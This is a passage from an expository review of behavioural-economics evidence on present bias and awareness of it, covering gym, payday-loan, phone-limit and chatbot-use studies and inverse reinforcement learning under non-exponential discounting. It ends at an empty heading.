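People who were more present-biased about effort also tended to be more present-biased about money, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was only 0.30 for people's beliefs about their own future present bias (β̂). Each person answered just 45 questions, so errors in the individual estimates probably affect both figures. Still, an assistant should not assume that a user who is realistic about deadlines is also realistic about spending.

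### Paying for an incentive to change one's own behavior

Someone who predicts their own behavior correctly may be sophisticated, meaning they have present bias and foresee it, or may have no present bias. How much they will pay to change their later behavior helps distinguish these two cases.

DellaVigna and Malmendier's work on gym memberships provided early field evidence. Many gyms charge a high fixed fee and little or nothing per visit. A person who knows they are present-biased may like such a contract because cheap visits will make them go more often. But it also appeals to a naive person who overestimates how often they will go, and to a time-consistent person who will go often. Buying a membership is therefore compatible with any value of β̂, though economists usually cite the gym evidence as a sign of naivete.

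Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, measured awareness more directly in an experiment on gym attendance. They asked people how often they would go with and without a payment for each visit, and how much they valued that incentive. To see why the answers reveal β̂, suppose a gym-goer can earn 1 unit for each visit over the next 28 days. Each day, the effort of going is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 units, and a visit still brings a benefit of 8. The incentive and any fixed sum the person accepts instead are both paid at the end of the 28 days, so β does not affect the comparison between them.

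A time-consistent person would make most of these visits anyway and collects the money for them. The incentive also leads to extra visits on days when the effort is between 8 and 9. These visits take more effort than they are worth without the payment, so on average half of the payment only makes up for the excess effort. The incentive is therefore worth less to this person than the cash they expect to earn.

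Someone with β̂ = 0.8 expects the incentive to get them to the gym on days when the effort is between 6.4 and 7.2. They want to make these visits because the benefit is 8, but they expect to skip them without the incentive. The extra visits are therefore a gain on top of the cash.

| | β̂ = 1 | β̂ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected visits without the incentive | 22.4 | 17.9 |
| Expected visits with the incentive, and so expected cash | 25.2 | 20.2 |
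| Value of the incentive to a time-consistent person with these expectations | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| Value this person gives the incentive | 23.8 | 22.8 |

The table omits the person's actual β because the value they place on the incentive depends only on what they expect to do. A naive person with β = 0.7 would give the same answers as a time-consistent one. The naive person would pay slightly more for the incentive than the person with β̂ = 0.8, because they expect to earn more from it. An analyst who asked for the price but not the forecast would therefore wrongly conclude that the naive person foresees more present bias.

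In general, let n(p) be the number of visits a person expects to make when each visit pays p, and w(p) the value they give that incentive. Carrera and colleagues show that if the effort on one day is independent of the effort on another, then

$$w'(p) = n(p) + (1-\hat\beta)(b+p)\,n'(p)$$

The first term is what a small increase in p would be worth to a time-consistent person. They call the second term the behavior change premium. It is positive only if β̂ is below 1, so in this model, a person who values an incentive at more than the cash they expect to earn must expect to be present-biased. A smaller premium can also show this, if the person's forecasts accurately reflect their beliefs. Calculating β̂ also requires an estimate of the benefit b.

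Carrera and colleagues studied 1,248 members of a fitness center in a large Midwestern US city. On average, members predicted 11.5 visits over four weeks without an incentive, and those who received none made 7.2. With $7 per visit, they predicted 17.7 and made 13.3. At $1 per visit, they expected to earn $12.92 but valued the incentive at $18.30. Part of this difference may arise only because people like to accept offers. Carrera and colleagues therefore prefer a measure that excludes the change from no incentive to $1 per visit, and find that members valued each extra visit by their future selves at $1.78.

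The individual measurements behind this average are noisy. In a third of them the premium was negative, which would mean that the person wanted to go to the gym less. Carrera and colleagues think most of these were mistakes in valuing the incentives. Such mistakes cancel out in an average over many people if they are as often too high as too low, but an assistant would have to ask a single user many times to average them out.

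To estimate β and β̂ separately, Carrera and colleagues also need to know the benefit of a visit. If members were charged that amount per visit, they would have no reason to go, whatever their present bias. The researchers therefore extend the curves for predicted and actual visits down to the point where both reach zero, and estimate the benefit at $9.66. A charge of that size is well outside the range of incentives they tested, and the estimate assumes that the effort of a visit follows an exponential distribution. They estimate β at 0.55 and β̂ at 0.84, so members foresaw about a third of their present bias.

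### Teaching people about their bias

Carrera and colleagues also tested whether they could make members' predictions more realistic. In the first wave, they showed a random half of the participants a graph of their gym visits over the previous 20 weeks, but this had no effect on predictions. In later waves, participants also had to estimate their weekly average from the graph, and read that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. Predictions then became more realistic, though still too high.

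The improved treatment lowered β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78 and left the estimates of β and of the benefit almost unchanged. It also raised the behavior change premium from $0.66 to about $2 for each dollar added to the incentive. Carrera and colleagues argue that this supports their interpretation of the prediction errors. If members had only underestimated how busy they would be, the information would have made their forecasts more accurate without making them more willing to pay for an incentive. This is good evidence that naivete contributed to the errors, although the information could also have corrected other kinds of optimism.

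A fitness app that only displays a user's history may therefore do little to improve their self-knowledge. Yet people's beliefs about their own behavior seem to need correcting. In a related analysis, gym members overestimated both their past and future attendance, and those who overestimated their past attendance more were also more naive about their self-control.

### Borrowers who know what they will do

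The clearest evidence of sophistication comes from people who take out payday loans, which are small loans due on the borrower's next payday. A typical loan costs $15 per $100 for two weeks, or 391 percent a year. For *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Allcott, Kim and colleagues worked with a large lender to find out whether borrowers foresee how often they will borrow again. Their main sample was 1,205 customers at 41 Indiana stores in early 2019.

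Borrowers first gave the probability that they would take out another payday loan within eight weeks. They then chose between various guaranteed amounts of money and $100 that they would get only if they did not borrow during those eight weeks. Either payment would arrive within about 12 weeks. A state database showed whether they borrowed again from any payday lender.

Allcott and colleagues give an example of how a time-consistent person would value the $100 offer. Suppose a borrower thinks they have a 30 percent chance of avoiding another loan without the offer and a 50 percent chance with it. The offer's expected cash value is $50, but it is worth less than that to the borrower because avoiding a loan to earn the money is sometimes hard. As with the gym incentive, the analyst averages the two chances, so the offer is worth about $40 to a time-consistent borrower who doesn't mind risk.

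The actual borrowers valued the offer 30 percent more than this method predicts. In the example, they would want a guaranteed $52 to give it up. Their choices about a coin flip for $100 showed that most disliked risk, which should have made the offer less attractive, so the true premium is probably larger. Some of the premium could come from the survey's description of the offer as "extra motivation to stay debt-free", although borrowers were also told that guaranteed money would avoid pressure.

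On average, borrowers predicted a 70 percent chance of borrowing again, and 74 percent of those without the offer did so. Before releasing the results, Allcott and colleagues asked 103 experts on payday lending and behavioral economics what to expect. The average expert expected borrowers to underestimate the probability by 30 percentage points, rather than the actual 4.

The error was concentrated among inexperienced borrowers. Those who had taken out three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated the probability by 20 percentage points. The rest were right on average. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people learn from repeated borrowing, because the stakes are high and the feedback is clear. This is plausible, but they compared different people rather than the same people over time. Borrowers who expect to stay in debt,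 and do, will also end up in the experienced group.

According to Carrera and colleagues, the estimates in the version accepted for publication are 0.74 for β and 0.77 for β̂. In the September 2020 version, β ranged from 0.74 to 0.83 and β̂ from 0.76 to 0.87, depending on how risk-averse borrowers were assumed to be. β and β̂ were close in every case because borrowers' predictions were close to their behavior.

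| Setting | β | β̂ | Share of bias foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription over seven weeks (Augenblick and Rabin) | 0.83 | At least 0.96 | At most 24% |
| Effort in an online laboratory (Fedyk) | 0.82 | 1.03 | None |
| Transcription over three days | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 | 57–67% |
| Gym visits (Carrera and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.84 | 36% |
| Payday loans (Allcott and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.77 | 88% |

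The share of the bias that people foresee varies much more across settings than β does. An assistant that has no data about a user's self-awareness therefore cannot safely use a β̂ estimated from another activity. Feedback alone does not explain this variation, because gym members also find out every week how often they went. Perhaps people forget a skipped visit more easily than a loan.

Which policies help borrowers also depends on how well they foresee their own bias. Allcott and colleagues judge welfare by the long-run criterion, which evaluates outcomes as if β were 1. In their simulations, borrowers with the estimated β and β̂ get 89 to 96 percent of the benefit that time-consistent borrowers would get from access to the loans. A ban makes them worse off because they mostly foresaw the cost of repeated borrowing when they took out the loan. A limit on consecutive loans might help in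 some versions of the model. Borrowers who know about their bias still put off repaying longer than they would like, and a limit makes them repay sooner.

More than half of the experts thought that bans were good for borrowers. An assistant that shared their view of borrowers might try to keep every user away from payday loans, and in this model doing so would harm most of them. But the model takes the borrowers' initial need for money as given, and the survey included only a small fraction of the 13,191 people who took out loans at the stores while it was running.

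### What a commitment does and does not reveal

Economists have often treated demand for commitment devices as conclusive evidence of sophistication. Carrera and colleagues tested this in the same gym experiment. Members chose between $80 for sure and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so its only possible advantage is that it makes the person go more often. Even so, 64 percent chose it for 8 visits, 49 percent for 12 and 32 percent for 16.

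They also offered members $80 for going to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times, again as an alternative to $80 for sure. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted the contract to go less with the same threshold. Nobody can want to go both at least 12 times and at most 11 times, so at least one of these choices had nothing to do with self-control.

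Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because only a few percent of participants failed the attention or comprehension checks, and excluding them hardly changed the results. People also did not mistake one kind of contract for the other, since those who expected to go often were more likely to accept the contracts for more visits and less likely to accept those for fewer. Carrera and colleagues conclude that people find such contracts hard to value, or feel some pressure to say yes.

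Random mistakes of this kind do not cancel out in yes-or-no choices. If 5 percent of people want a contract and 10 percent of all choices are mistakes, about 14 percent of people will accept it, and most of those who accept will not want it. The prices people give for incentives do not have this problem, because a price can be too low as well as too high.

Sophisticated people may also have good reasons to refuse a penalty for skipping the gym. Suppose again that a person has β̂ = 0.8, gets a benefit of 8 from going, and faces an effort that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A penalty large enough to make them go every day would add an average of 0.8 units on the 16 percent of days when the effort is between 6.4 and 8. But it would also make them go on the 20 percent of days when the effort is above 8, at an average loss of 1 unit. The expected gain of 0.128 is smaller than the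 expected loss of 0.2. Smaller penalties are no better, because the person would sometimes stay at home and pay. This person knows they are present-biased and would pay extra for an incentive, as the earlier table showed, but they would be right to turn down every penalty.

Under enough uncertainty, people who become more aware of their bias can find commitment even less attractive, because they now expect to fail and pay more often. This happened in the experiment, where the information that made members more realistic increased the premium they placed on incentives but reduced their demand for contracts to attend more. The more members overestimated their attendance, the more likely they were to accept these contracts. For some users, accepting a commitment may therefore be a sign of naivete.

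Carrera and colleagues assigned the 12-visit contract at random to some participants, and it raised attendance by 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it and by 4.0 among those who had not. However, 35 percent of those who had wanted it missed the target and lost $80, an average loss of $28 across everyone who had wanted it. In their model, an extra visit brings a long-run gain of at most about $4.39, so 3.5 extra visits are worth no more than about $15. In their full calculation, people who chose the 12-visit contract lost $18.69 on average, compared with $7.91 for the 8-visit contract and $10.51 for the 16-visit contract.

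The contracts were better for society as a whole than for the participants, because the forfeited money is not wasted. Carrera and colleagues find that they were modestly beneficial by this standard, but that paying everyone a small amount per visit would have done much more good for the same increase in attendance. These figures depend on the estimated benefit of $9.66 and on the long-run criterion, but the finding that people accepted contradictory contracts does not.

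The problem also affects estimates of β. The study of hypertension care in rural Punjab that Mahajan and colleagues cite estimated both β and β̂ from people's choices of commitment contracts. If some of those choices were mistakes, both estimates could be wrong. The same doubt applies to the limits people set on their phones.

An assistant could try to detect such mistakes by occasionally offering the opposite commitment. A user who agrees to both a minimum and a maximum number of workouts is probably being agreeable. But this check is not enough to identify sophisticated users. Even the gym members who accepted a contract to go more and refused the one to go less did not place a higher premium on changing their behavior than others.

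Experience may make commitment choices more informative. Carrera and colleagues cite a study of data-entry workers by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan. In that study, demand for commitment was related to signs of time inconsistency only after workers had tried the contracts repeatedly. An assistant would probably learn more from whether a user renews a commitment after several months than from whether they accept the first offer.

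## Separating self-control problems from habit in phone and chatbot use

A usage log can look the same whether someone spends hours a day on social media because they enjoy it, because past use has made it a habit, or because they are giving in to a temptation they had planned to resist. To separate these three reasons, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, offered screen time limits to American smartphone users. People can renew or drop such a limit every day, so their use of limits is more informative than a single decision about a gym contract.

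Habit formation means that use today increases the desire for use later. It is easy to confuse with a self-control problem because both can keep use high. But a habit isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who has found interesting people to follow, for example, has a good reason to come back more often.

### Payments and limits

In spring 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 adults who agreed to install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsing, which together took up an average of 153 minutes of participants' day. The study's results for "social media" therefore include web browsing, which made up 44 of those minutes.

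A random quarter of participants were offered money to use these apps less for three weeks. They earned $50 for each hour by which they cut their daily average below a personal benchmark, up to $150, or $2.50 per hour of use avoided. They learned about the offer three weeks before it began. Separately, a random 60 percent could set daily limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people who reached one either had to wait before extending it or could not extend it at all.

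The payment reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After it ended, the same people still used the apps 19 minutes less per day for three weeks and 12 minutes less per day for the next three. The limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. Nobody was paid to set limits, but 89 percent set limits tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78 percent still had such limits in the last three weeks.

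### What each part of the experiment identifies

The model has no β. Instead, it includes a temptation γ, the extra value that an hour on the apps seems to have at the moment of use but not in advance. (This γ is measured in dollars per hour and is unrelated to the earlier uses of the letter.) The two approaches make similar predictions, but this one is easier to estimate for a single tempting product. In the simpler version, which Allcott and colleagues use for their main results, daily hours of use in a three-week period t are

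$$x_t = \frac{\xi_t + \zeta s_t + \gamma - p_t}{-\eta}$$

Use x increases with enjoyment ξ, the stock of past use s, and temptation γ. It decreases with the price p, the payment a person gives up by using the apps for another hour. ζ measures how strongly past use increases current desire, and η, which is negative, measures how quickly additional hours lose their value. The stock of past use follows s_{t+1} = ρ(s_t + x_t), so a higher ρ means habits last longer.

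Enjoyment (ξ) and temptation (γ) appear in the equation only as a sum. With the estimated values of the other parameters, average use of 153 minutes a day implies that ξ + γ is about $3.50 per hour. That could be $3.50 of enjoyment and no temptation, or $2.40 of enjoyment and $1.10 of temptation, and a person would respond to a payment the same way in either case. Limits can distinguish the two cases, as binding sign-ups do at the gym, because people set them in advance, when temptation does not affect their choice.

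| Part of the experiment | Result | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Use during the payment | 56 minutes less per day | Response to price, η |
| Use after the payment | 19, then 12 minutes less | Strength and persistence of habit, ζ and ρ |
| Use just before the payment | About 2 minutes less | How much people take habit into account |
| Optional limits | 24 minutes less in the first three weeks | Temptation, γ |
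| Predictions without payment or limits | 6 minutes too low | The part of γ that people do not foresee |
| Valuations of the payment and the limits | $64 and $4.20 on average | The part of γ that people foresee |

A payment of $2.50 per hour reduced use by about 0.93 hours a day, so −η is 2.5/0.93, or about 2.68. The limits reduced use by about 0.4 hours a day, as much as a price of $1.09 per hour would. If the limits remove all temptation, γ is $1.09. By the same calculation, people's 6-minute prediction error corresponds to $0.27 per hour, so they foresaw about three quarters of their temptation. But the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use, and they might have predicted less accurately without the reminder.

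People who take habit into account should cut back before the payment begins, because this makes it easier to earn the money later. According to the model, participants who fully accounted for habit would have used the apps 16 minutes less per day during the waiting period. They actually cut back by about 2 minutes in the second half of that period, which Allcott and colleagues focus on because an earlier dip may have had other causes. Yet participants predicted the payment's lasting effect quite accurately. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people know about habit formation but ignore it when they decide how much to use their phones. In the β-δ model, however, strong present bias would also make people less willing to prepare, so this conclusion depends on the temptation model.

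### How 24 minutes becomes 31 percent

A reduction of 24 minutes is only 16 percent of 153. Allcott and colleagues reach 31 percent by adding the long-run effect of habit. Less use now means a smaller stock of past use, which reduces later use and so shrinks the stock further. With no payment, use eventually settles at

$$x = \frac{\xi + \gamma}{-\eta - \zeta\rho/(1-\rho)}$$

The estimates of ζ and ρ are 3.08 and 0.30, so the denominator is about 1.37 rather than 2.68. Removing a temptation of $1.09 then reduces use by 0.8 hours (48 minutes) a day, which is 31 percent of 153 minutes.

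The limits never had an effect this large. Under the model, their effect should have grown as habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, from 24 minutes in the first three weeks to 19 in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. If habits respond differently, the payment data cannot justify doubling the effect of the limits. The experiment therefore provides much better evidence for the 16 percent than for the 31 percent.

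In the model, habit explains more use than temptation does. Removing habit formation but leaving temptation would reduce use by 75 minutes a day. An assistant that treated all habitual use as a failure of self-control would therefore greatly overestimate how much its user wanted to cut back.

### How much the estimate depends on assumptions

In the online appendix, Allcott and colleagues recalculate the effect under other assumptions. The table shows some of the results for the simpler version of the model.

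| How they estimate temptation | Temptation per hour | Effect on daily use | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the limits (main estimate) | $1.09 | 47.5 minutes | 31% |
| Value people place on the limits | $1.41 | 61.5 minutes | 40% |
| Value people place on the payment | $1.61 | 70.5 minutes | 46% |
| Value of the limits, allowing for use on other devices | $2.09 | 91.3 minutes | 60% |
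| Effect of the limits, if they remove only part of the temptation | $2.82 | 123 minutes | 80% |
| Value of the limits, if they remove only part of the temptation | $0.98 | 42.7 minutes | 28% |

A version of the model in which people pay some attention to habit gives the highest estimate, 127 minutes or 83 percent of use. The main estimate is also subject to sampling error, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 34 to 75 minutes, or 22 to 49 percent.

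The highest estimates come from asking people how much they would ideally have cut their phone use. Those with limits would have cut it by a further 9.5 percent, and those without by 15 percent. Allcott and colleagues infer that the limits removed only about 38 percent of the temptation, so the full effect must be much larger than the one they measured. But at the start of the study, participants wanted to cut their total phone use of 333 minutes a day by an average of 19 percent, or roughly an hour. That is about half of the 123 minutes that the calculation attributes to temptation, so an estimate of 80 percent is hard to reconcile with what people said they wanted.

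All these estimates assume that demand for limits reflects self-control problems, but Carrera and colleagues' gym experiment gives reason to doubt this. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept using the limits for weeks, and that those who used them more also reported more signs of addiction. This is good evidence that self-control problems exist, but weaker evidence of their size, because the surveys encouraged participants to set limits that matched their ideal use.

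Ek and Samahita (2023), in *Too much commitment?*, gave people a tedious task with tempting YouTube videos available and let them pay for a chance to have the videos removed. A significant share overestimated how much they needed the videos removed, so estimates of self-control problems based on what people will pay could be too high.

Acland and Chow let players of an online game limit their own playing time, and about 25 percent set limits. Offering the limits made sessions 2.8 percent shorter and 6.1 percent less frequent, but people kept playing the game for 5.5 percent more weeks. An assistant that judged a limit only by whether its user kept using a product longer could easily mistake a successful limit for a failure.

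The phone limits saved 22 minutes on the restricted apps, but participants spent more than half of that time on other apps on the same phone. They also reported using the restricted apps slightly more on other devices. An assistant that monitored only the restricted apps would overestimate how much screen time it had saved.

### The 2026 policy brief

In *Digital addiction* (2026), a brief for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attribute "about one-third of social media use" to self-control problems. They emphasize that people differ widely. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants (26 percent in the 2022 revision of their paper) but more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They infer these figures from how strict each person's limits were, so differences in how people chose to use the tool also affect them.

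The study's data come from the start of the pandemic, before short videos became so popular, and from adults with an average age of 34. Reweighting the sample to resemble the US population more closely increases the estimated effect of self-control problems. The paper also argues that guiding participants through setting limits probably made the limits more effective.

The estimated cost of this overuse is small, about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or 22 cents a day. Participants gave up much of their use for only $2.50 per hour, which suggests they did not care strongly how they spent that time. The brief also notes that people can use a product more than they want to and still benefit greatly from having it. An assistant should therefore not assume that a user who wants to spend less time on an app would be better off without it.

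The brief suggests that policymakers could require platforms to offer better limits, prompt people to consider them, or set default limits that users can change. It also distinguishes addictive features from engaging ones. Both increase use, but a feature is addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on this distinction. It also matters for chatbots, because developers can't tell the two kinds of feature apart from engagement data alone.

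### Unwanted use of chatbots

Six studies from 2025 and 2026 examine heavy, regretted or unwanted use of AI chatbots. Several suggest that self-control problems exist, but none identifies them as the phone experiment does. To identify them, a study would have to compare what people wanted in advance with what they later did, and rule out habit and changed circumstances as explanations for the difference.

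The closest study, *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (Padiyath, Shen and Ericson, 2026), asked 217 students in a Python course to write contracts setting their own rules for using AI. One rule was to try a problem for 30 to 40 minutes before asking for help. Nobody enforced the rules. Of the 185 students who completed the final reflection, 21 said they had abandoned their rules under pressure, and 23 said they had forgotten about the contract between check-ins.

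These students had a plan and some did not follow it, but the evidence is all self-reported. An approaching deadline also makes quick help more valuable, so a time-consistent student might break a rule they wrote when they expected to have more time. One student described using AI after starting an assignment "way too last minute", which could reflect procrastination on the assignment rather than a temptation to use the chatbot.

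In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025), some students who could click a button to see a full solution blamed their use of it on a lack of self-control. One wrote, "don't give us the option to be lazy." This is a request for a commitment device, but the student did not have to give up anything to make the request.

People may also come to want a companion chatbot more while enjoying it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this with 2,028 UK adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to versions that were warm and sought a relationship or were cold and avoided one. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point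 scale, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, people reported feeling increasingly sad when conversations ended, especially with the warm versions. Those who had talked to the warm versions were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future.

Kirk and colleagues classify 23 percent of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the chatbot more over time but liked it less. That percentage is weak evidence by itself, because wanting and liking could each rise or fall, and random changes alone could put about a quarter of people in each of the four resulting groups. The study also randomly assigned people to warm or cold versions of the chatbot, which provides better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

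Even so, the experiment does not show that anyone used a chatbot more than they had planned to, because the researchers decided how often people talked to it. Their main measure of wanting was sadness at the end of conversations, and most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. They could have been sad about losing the chatbot without having had trouble controlling their use of it.

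The other three studies rely on self-reports or correlations:

- Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analyzed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use. They distinguish people absorbed in role-play, people attached to a companion, and people who cannot stop asking questions. The entries come from people who chose to write about such experiences, so they cannot show how common the problem is.
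- *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that heavier users had more problematic use and socialized less with other people. The study was a randomized trial, but this result is a correlation, and lonely people may simply use chatbots more.
- *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing scales of AI dependence did not match young adults' own reports of whether they were dependent. The groups differed in how often they used chatbots and how their use had changed, but not in how long their sessions lasted. An assistant that looked only for long sessions could therefore miss users who consider themselves dependent.

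A chatbot company could repeat the phone experiment by randomly offering users binding limits, paying others to use the chatbot less for a few weeks, and asking everyone to predict their use. It would need to separate conversations for work from those for companionship, because a busy week at work can give someone a good reason to exceed a limit. It would also need to know whether people who reached their limit stopped or switched to another company's chatbot.

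## Algorithms that infer goals from time-inconsistent behavior

The phone experiment could separate temptation from enjoyment because people set their limits in advance. Most programs that learn goals from behavior have only the behavior to learn from. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is closely related to the models economists fit to everyday choices. Both usually assume that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value, a rule computer scientists call softmax. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of learned travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. But more data cannot solve the identification problem that IRL shares with the economic models.

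### Adding present bias to the inference

The earliest remedy was to put the bias into the model of behavior. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that simulates naive and sophisticated people and works backward from their actions. In the simulation, a person who imagines taking action a in state s after a delay of d steps gives it the value

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\bigr]$$

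Here U is the utility of the action, k is the steepness of hyperbolic discounting, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. The person takes each action with probability proportional to e^{αEU}, where a higher α makes the choice less random.

Naive and sophisticated people differ only in how they predict a′. A naive person predicts it with the delay set to d + 1, as if their future self would still measure delays from today. A sophisticated person resets the delay to 0, because their future self will treat that moment as the present. Replacing the hyperbolic weight with 1 for the present and βδ^d for later steps would give the β-δ model.

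Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people looking for lunch. Alice walks toward a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the shop. For example, suppose k = 1, a donut is worth 10 units of utility and a meal at the cafe is worth 19. One donut shop is 5 steps from the starting point. The cafe is 8 steps away, and after 5 steps the route to it passes within one step of a second donut shop.

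At the start, the cafe is worth 19/9, or about 2.11, and the nearest donut 10/6, or about 1.67, so Alice sets off for the cafe. After 5 steps, a donut is worth 10/2 = 5 and the cafe 19/4 = 4.75, so she has a donut. Beth foresees this reversal. If the longer route takes 10 steps, the cafe is still worth 19/11, or about 1.73, slightly more than the nearest donut.

Alice's route makes little sense if she simply wanted a donut, because she passed up a closer one. If she is naive and chooses without noise, her route implies that the cafe is worth between 15 and 20 to her. Beth's route implies a value between 18.3 and 20. The upper limit is 20 because above that she could trust herself to walk past the shop.

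The program considers many combinations of utilities, k, α (which sets the amount of noise), beliefs about which restaurants are open, and type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated). It starts with equal probabilities within fixed ranges and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is given the observed actions. The result is a joint distribution, which shows, for example, that if k is larger, Beth must like the cafe more.

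Other explanations can fit the same routes. Alice might not have known that the closer shop was open, and Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. When Evans and colleagues asked for explanations of the routes without giving any background information, people cited false beliefs and differences in taste more often than temptation. The program produced the same ranking, because temptation explains the routes only if the utilities lie within a narrow range. But a separate group of 120 people, who knew that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the cafe before, rated temptation as the most plausible explanation.

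In the main example, a person visits the donut shop twice and the cafe once. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 percent thought the person preferred the cafe.

The example shows that a program can distinguish what someone values most from what they choose most often. However, 54 percent of 50 people is 27, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. The program's 0.59 also depends on its starting assumptions, and rises if those assumptions make random noise less likely. Agreement with human judges can only show that the program infers preferences the way people do, and Evans and colleagues say future work needs another standard.

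### Three ways to act on changing preferences

Evans and colleagues did not establish how much their program could learn from unlimited data. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) answer that question for any discount function d(t), where t is the delay and d(0) = 1.

Their example is also about a gym. Buying a membership lowers utility by 1, exercising in the next step lowers it by 16, and the benefit in the step after that raises it by 30. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the weights on the three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home. The β-δ model with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 also produces this reversal, with values of 6 before buying and −1 after.

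Skalse and Abate distinguish three policies, or rules for choosing actions:

- A resolute person keeps to the plan that was best at the start, so they buy the membership and exercise.
- A naive person makes a new plan at every step and expects to keep to it, so they buy the membership and go home.
- A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home, so they never buy the membership.

The three policies coincide if discounting is exponential. Otherwise, an observer who knows the discount function must also know which policy the person follows. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) presents methods for computing policies that stay optimal as judged from the starting point under general discount functions, much like a resolute person's policy. These methods could help an assistant carry out a plan for a user whose utilities it already knew, but they do not infer the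 utilities.

### What behavior leaves open

Let Q(s, a) be the total value that a person attaches to action a in state s, including the discounted value of what they expect to do later. With softmax choice, behavior reveals how much Q differs between the actions in each state, but not its overall level. Two reward functions therefore produce the same behavior exactly when

$$Q_2(s,a) = Q_1(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

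for some function Φ that depends only on the state. Skalse and Abate prove this for sophisticated people in their Theorem 6 and for naive people in Theorem 7. They also show that every possible Φ corresponds to some reward function, which an analyst can construct by working backward from the last step. Behavior thus leaves one number undetermined in every state. Economists fill the same gap when they set the utility of the reference option to zero.

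With exponential discounting, this ambiguity is harmless if the aim is only to find the best policy in the same environment at the same discount rate, because all the matching reward functions lead to the same best policy. Theorems 8 and 9 show that this is not guaranteed when the discount function changes.

Theorem 8 shows that if two discount functions differ at some delay short enough to matter, there is an environment in which every reward function can be paired with another that produces the same behavior under one discount function but different behavior under the other. Theorem 9 extends this to nearly all environments, provided that the two discount functions have different first-step ratios, d(1)/d(0). The environment only has to contain a state whose probability depends on which action the person chooses. Theorem 9 also shows that the paired reward functions have different optimal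 policies under exponential discounting at any rate γ other than the person's own first-step ratio.

That ratio is βδ for β-δ discounting and δ under the long-run criterion. The two are equal only if β is 1, so behavior in a single environment never reveals enough about a present-biased person's rewards to determine what would be best for them in the long run.

Suppose an assistant is given a user's exact discounting parameters, β = 0.7 and δ = 1. It calculates from how often the user goes to the gym that a visit is worth 0.4 less to them on the day than staying at home. This fits the familiar explanation that a visit takes 6 units of effort and brings 8 units of benefit later, since −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4. It also fits a user who gets 1 unit of pleasure from the visit and suffers 2 units of harm the next day, since 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.4. In the long run, a visit is worth +2 under the first explanation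 and −1 under the second, so the assistant cannot determine whether to encourage it, even with the exact value of β.

Adding x units to an action's reward tomorrow and subtracting βδx from its reward today leaves the person's choice unchanged but changes the action's long-run value by δ(1 − β)x. Since x can be any number, this can reverse any long-run comparison of this kind unless β is 1.

The product βδ was also what economists could estimate most precisely from everyday choices. They were trying to estimate how people discount, whereas Theorem 9 applies even to an observer who already knows how the person discounts. But both results arise because a person weighing today against tomorrow uses only βδ. If nothing matters beyond tomorrow, an observer can learn enough to compute the best policy for someone who discounts exponentially at the rate βδ. That policy reproduces the user's impatience.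 With longer horizons, Theorem 8 implies that an observer cannot learn even this much in some environments, because the β-δ model weights the day after tomorrow by βδ², while exponential discounting at the rate βδ weights it by β²δ².

These theorems place no limits on what people might want. Anyone who knows that exercise is tiring would reject the explanation in which a visit is pleasant today and harmful tomorrow. For other activities, such as reading the news or answering messages late at night, an assistant may not know enough to rule out similar explanations. Skalse and Abate also assume that the observer uses the correct discount function and leave the effect of using a wrong one to future work.

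### Why simplicity cannot separate bias from preference

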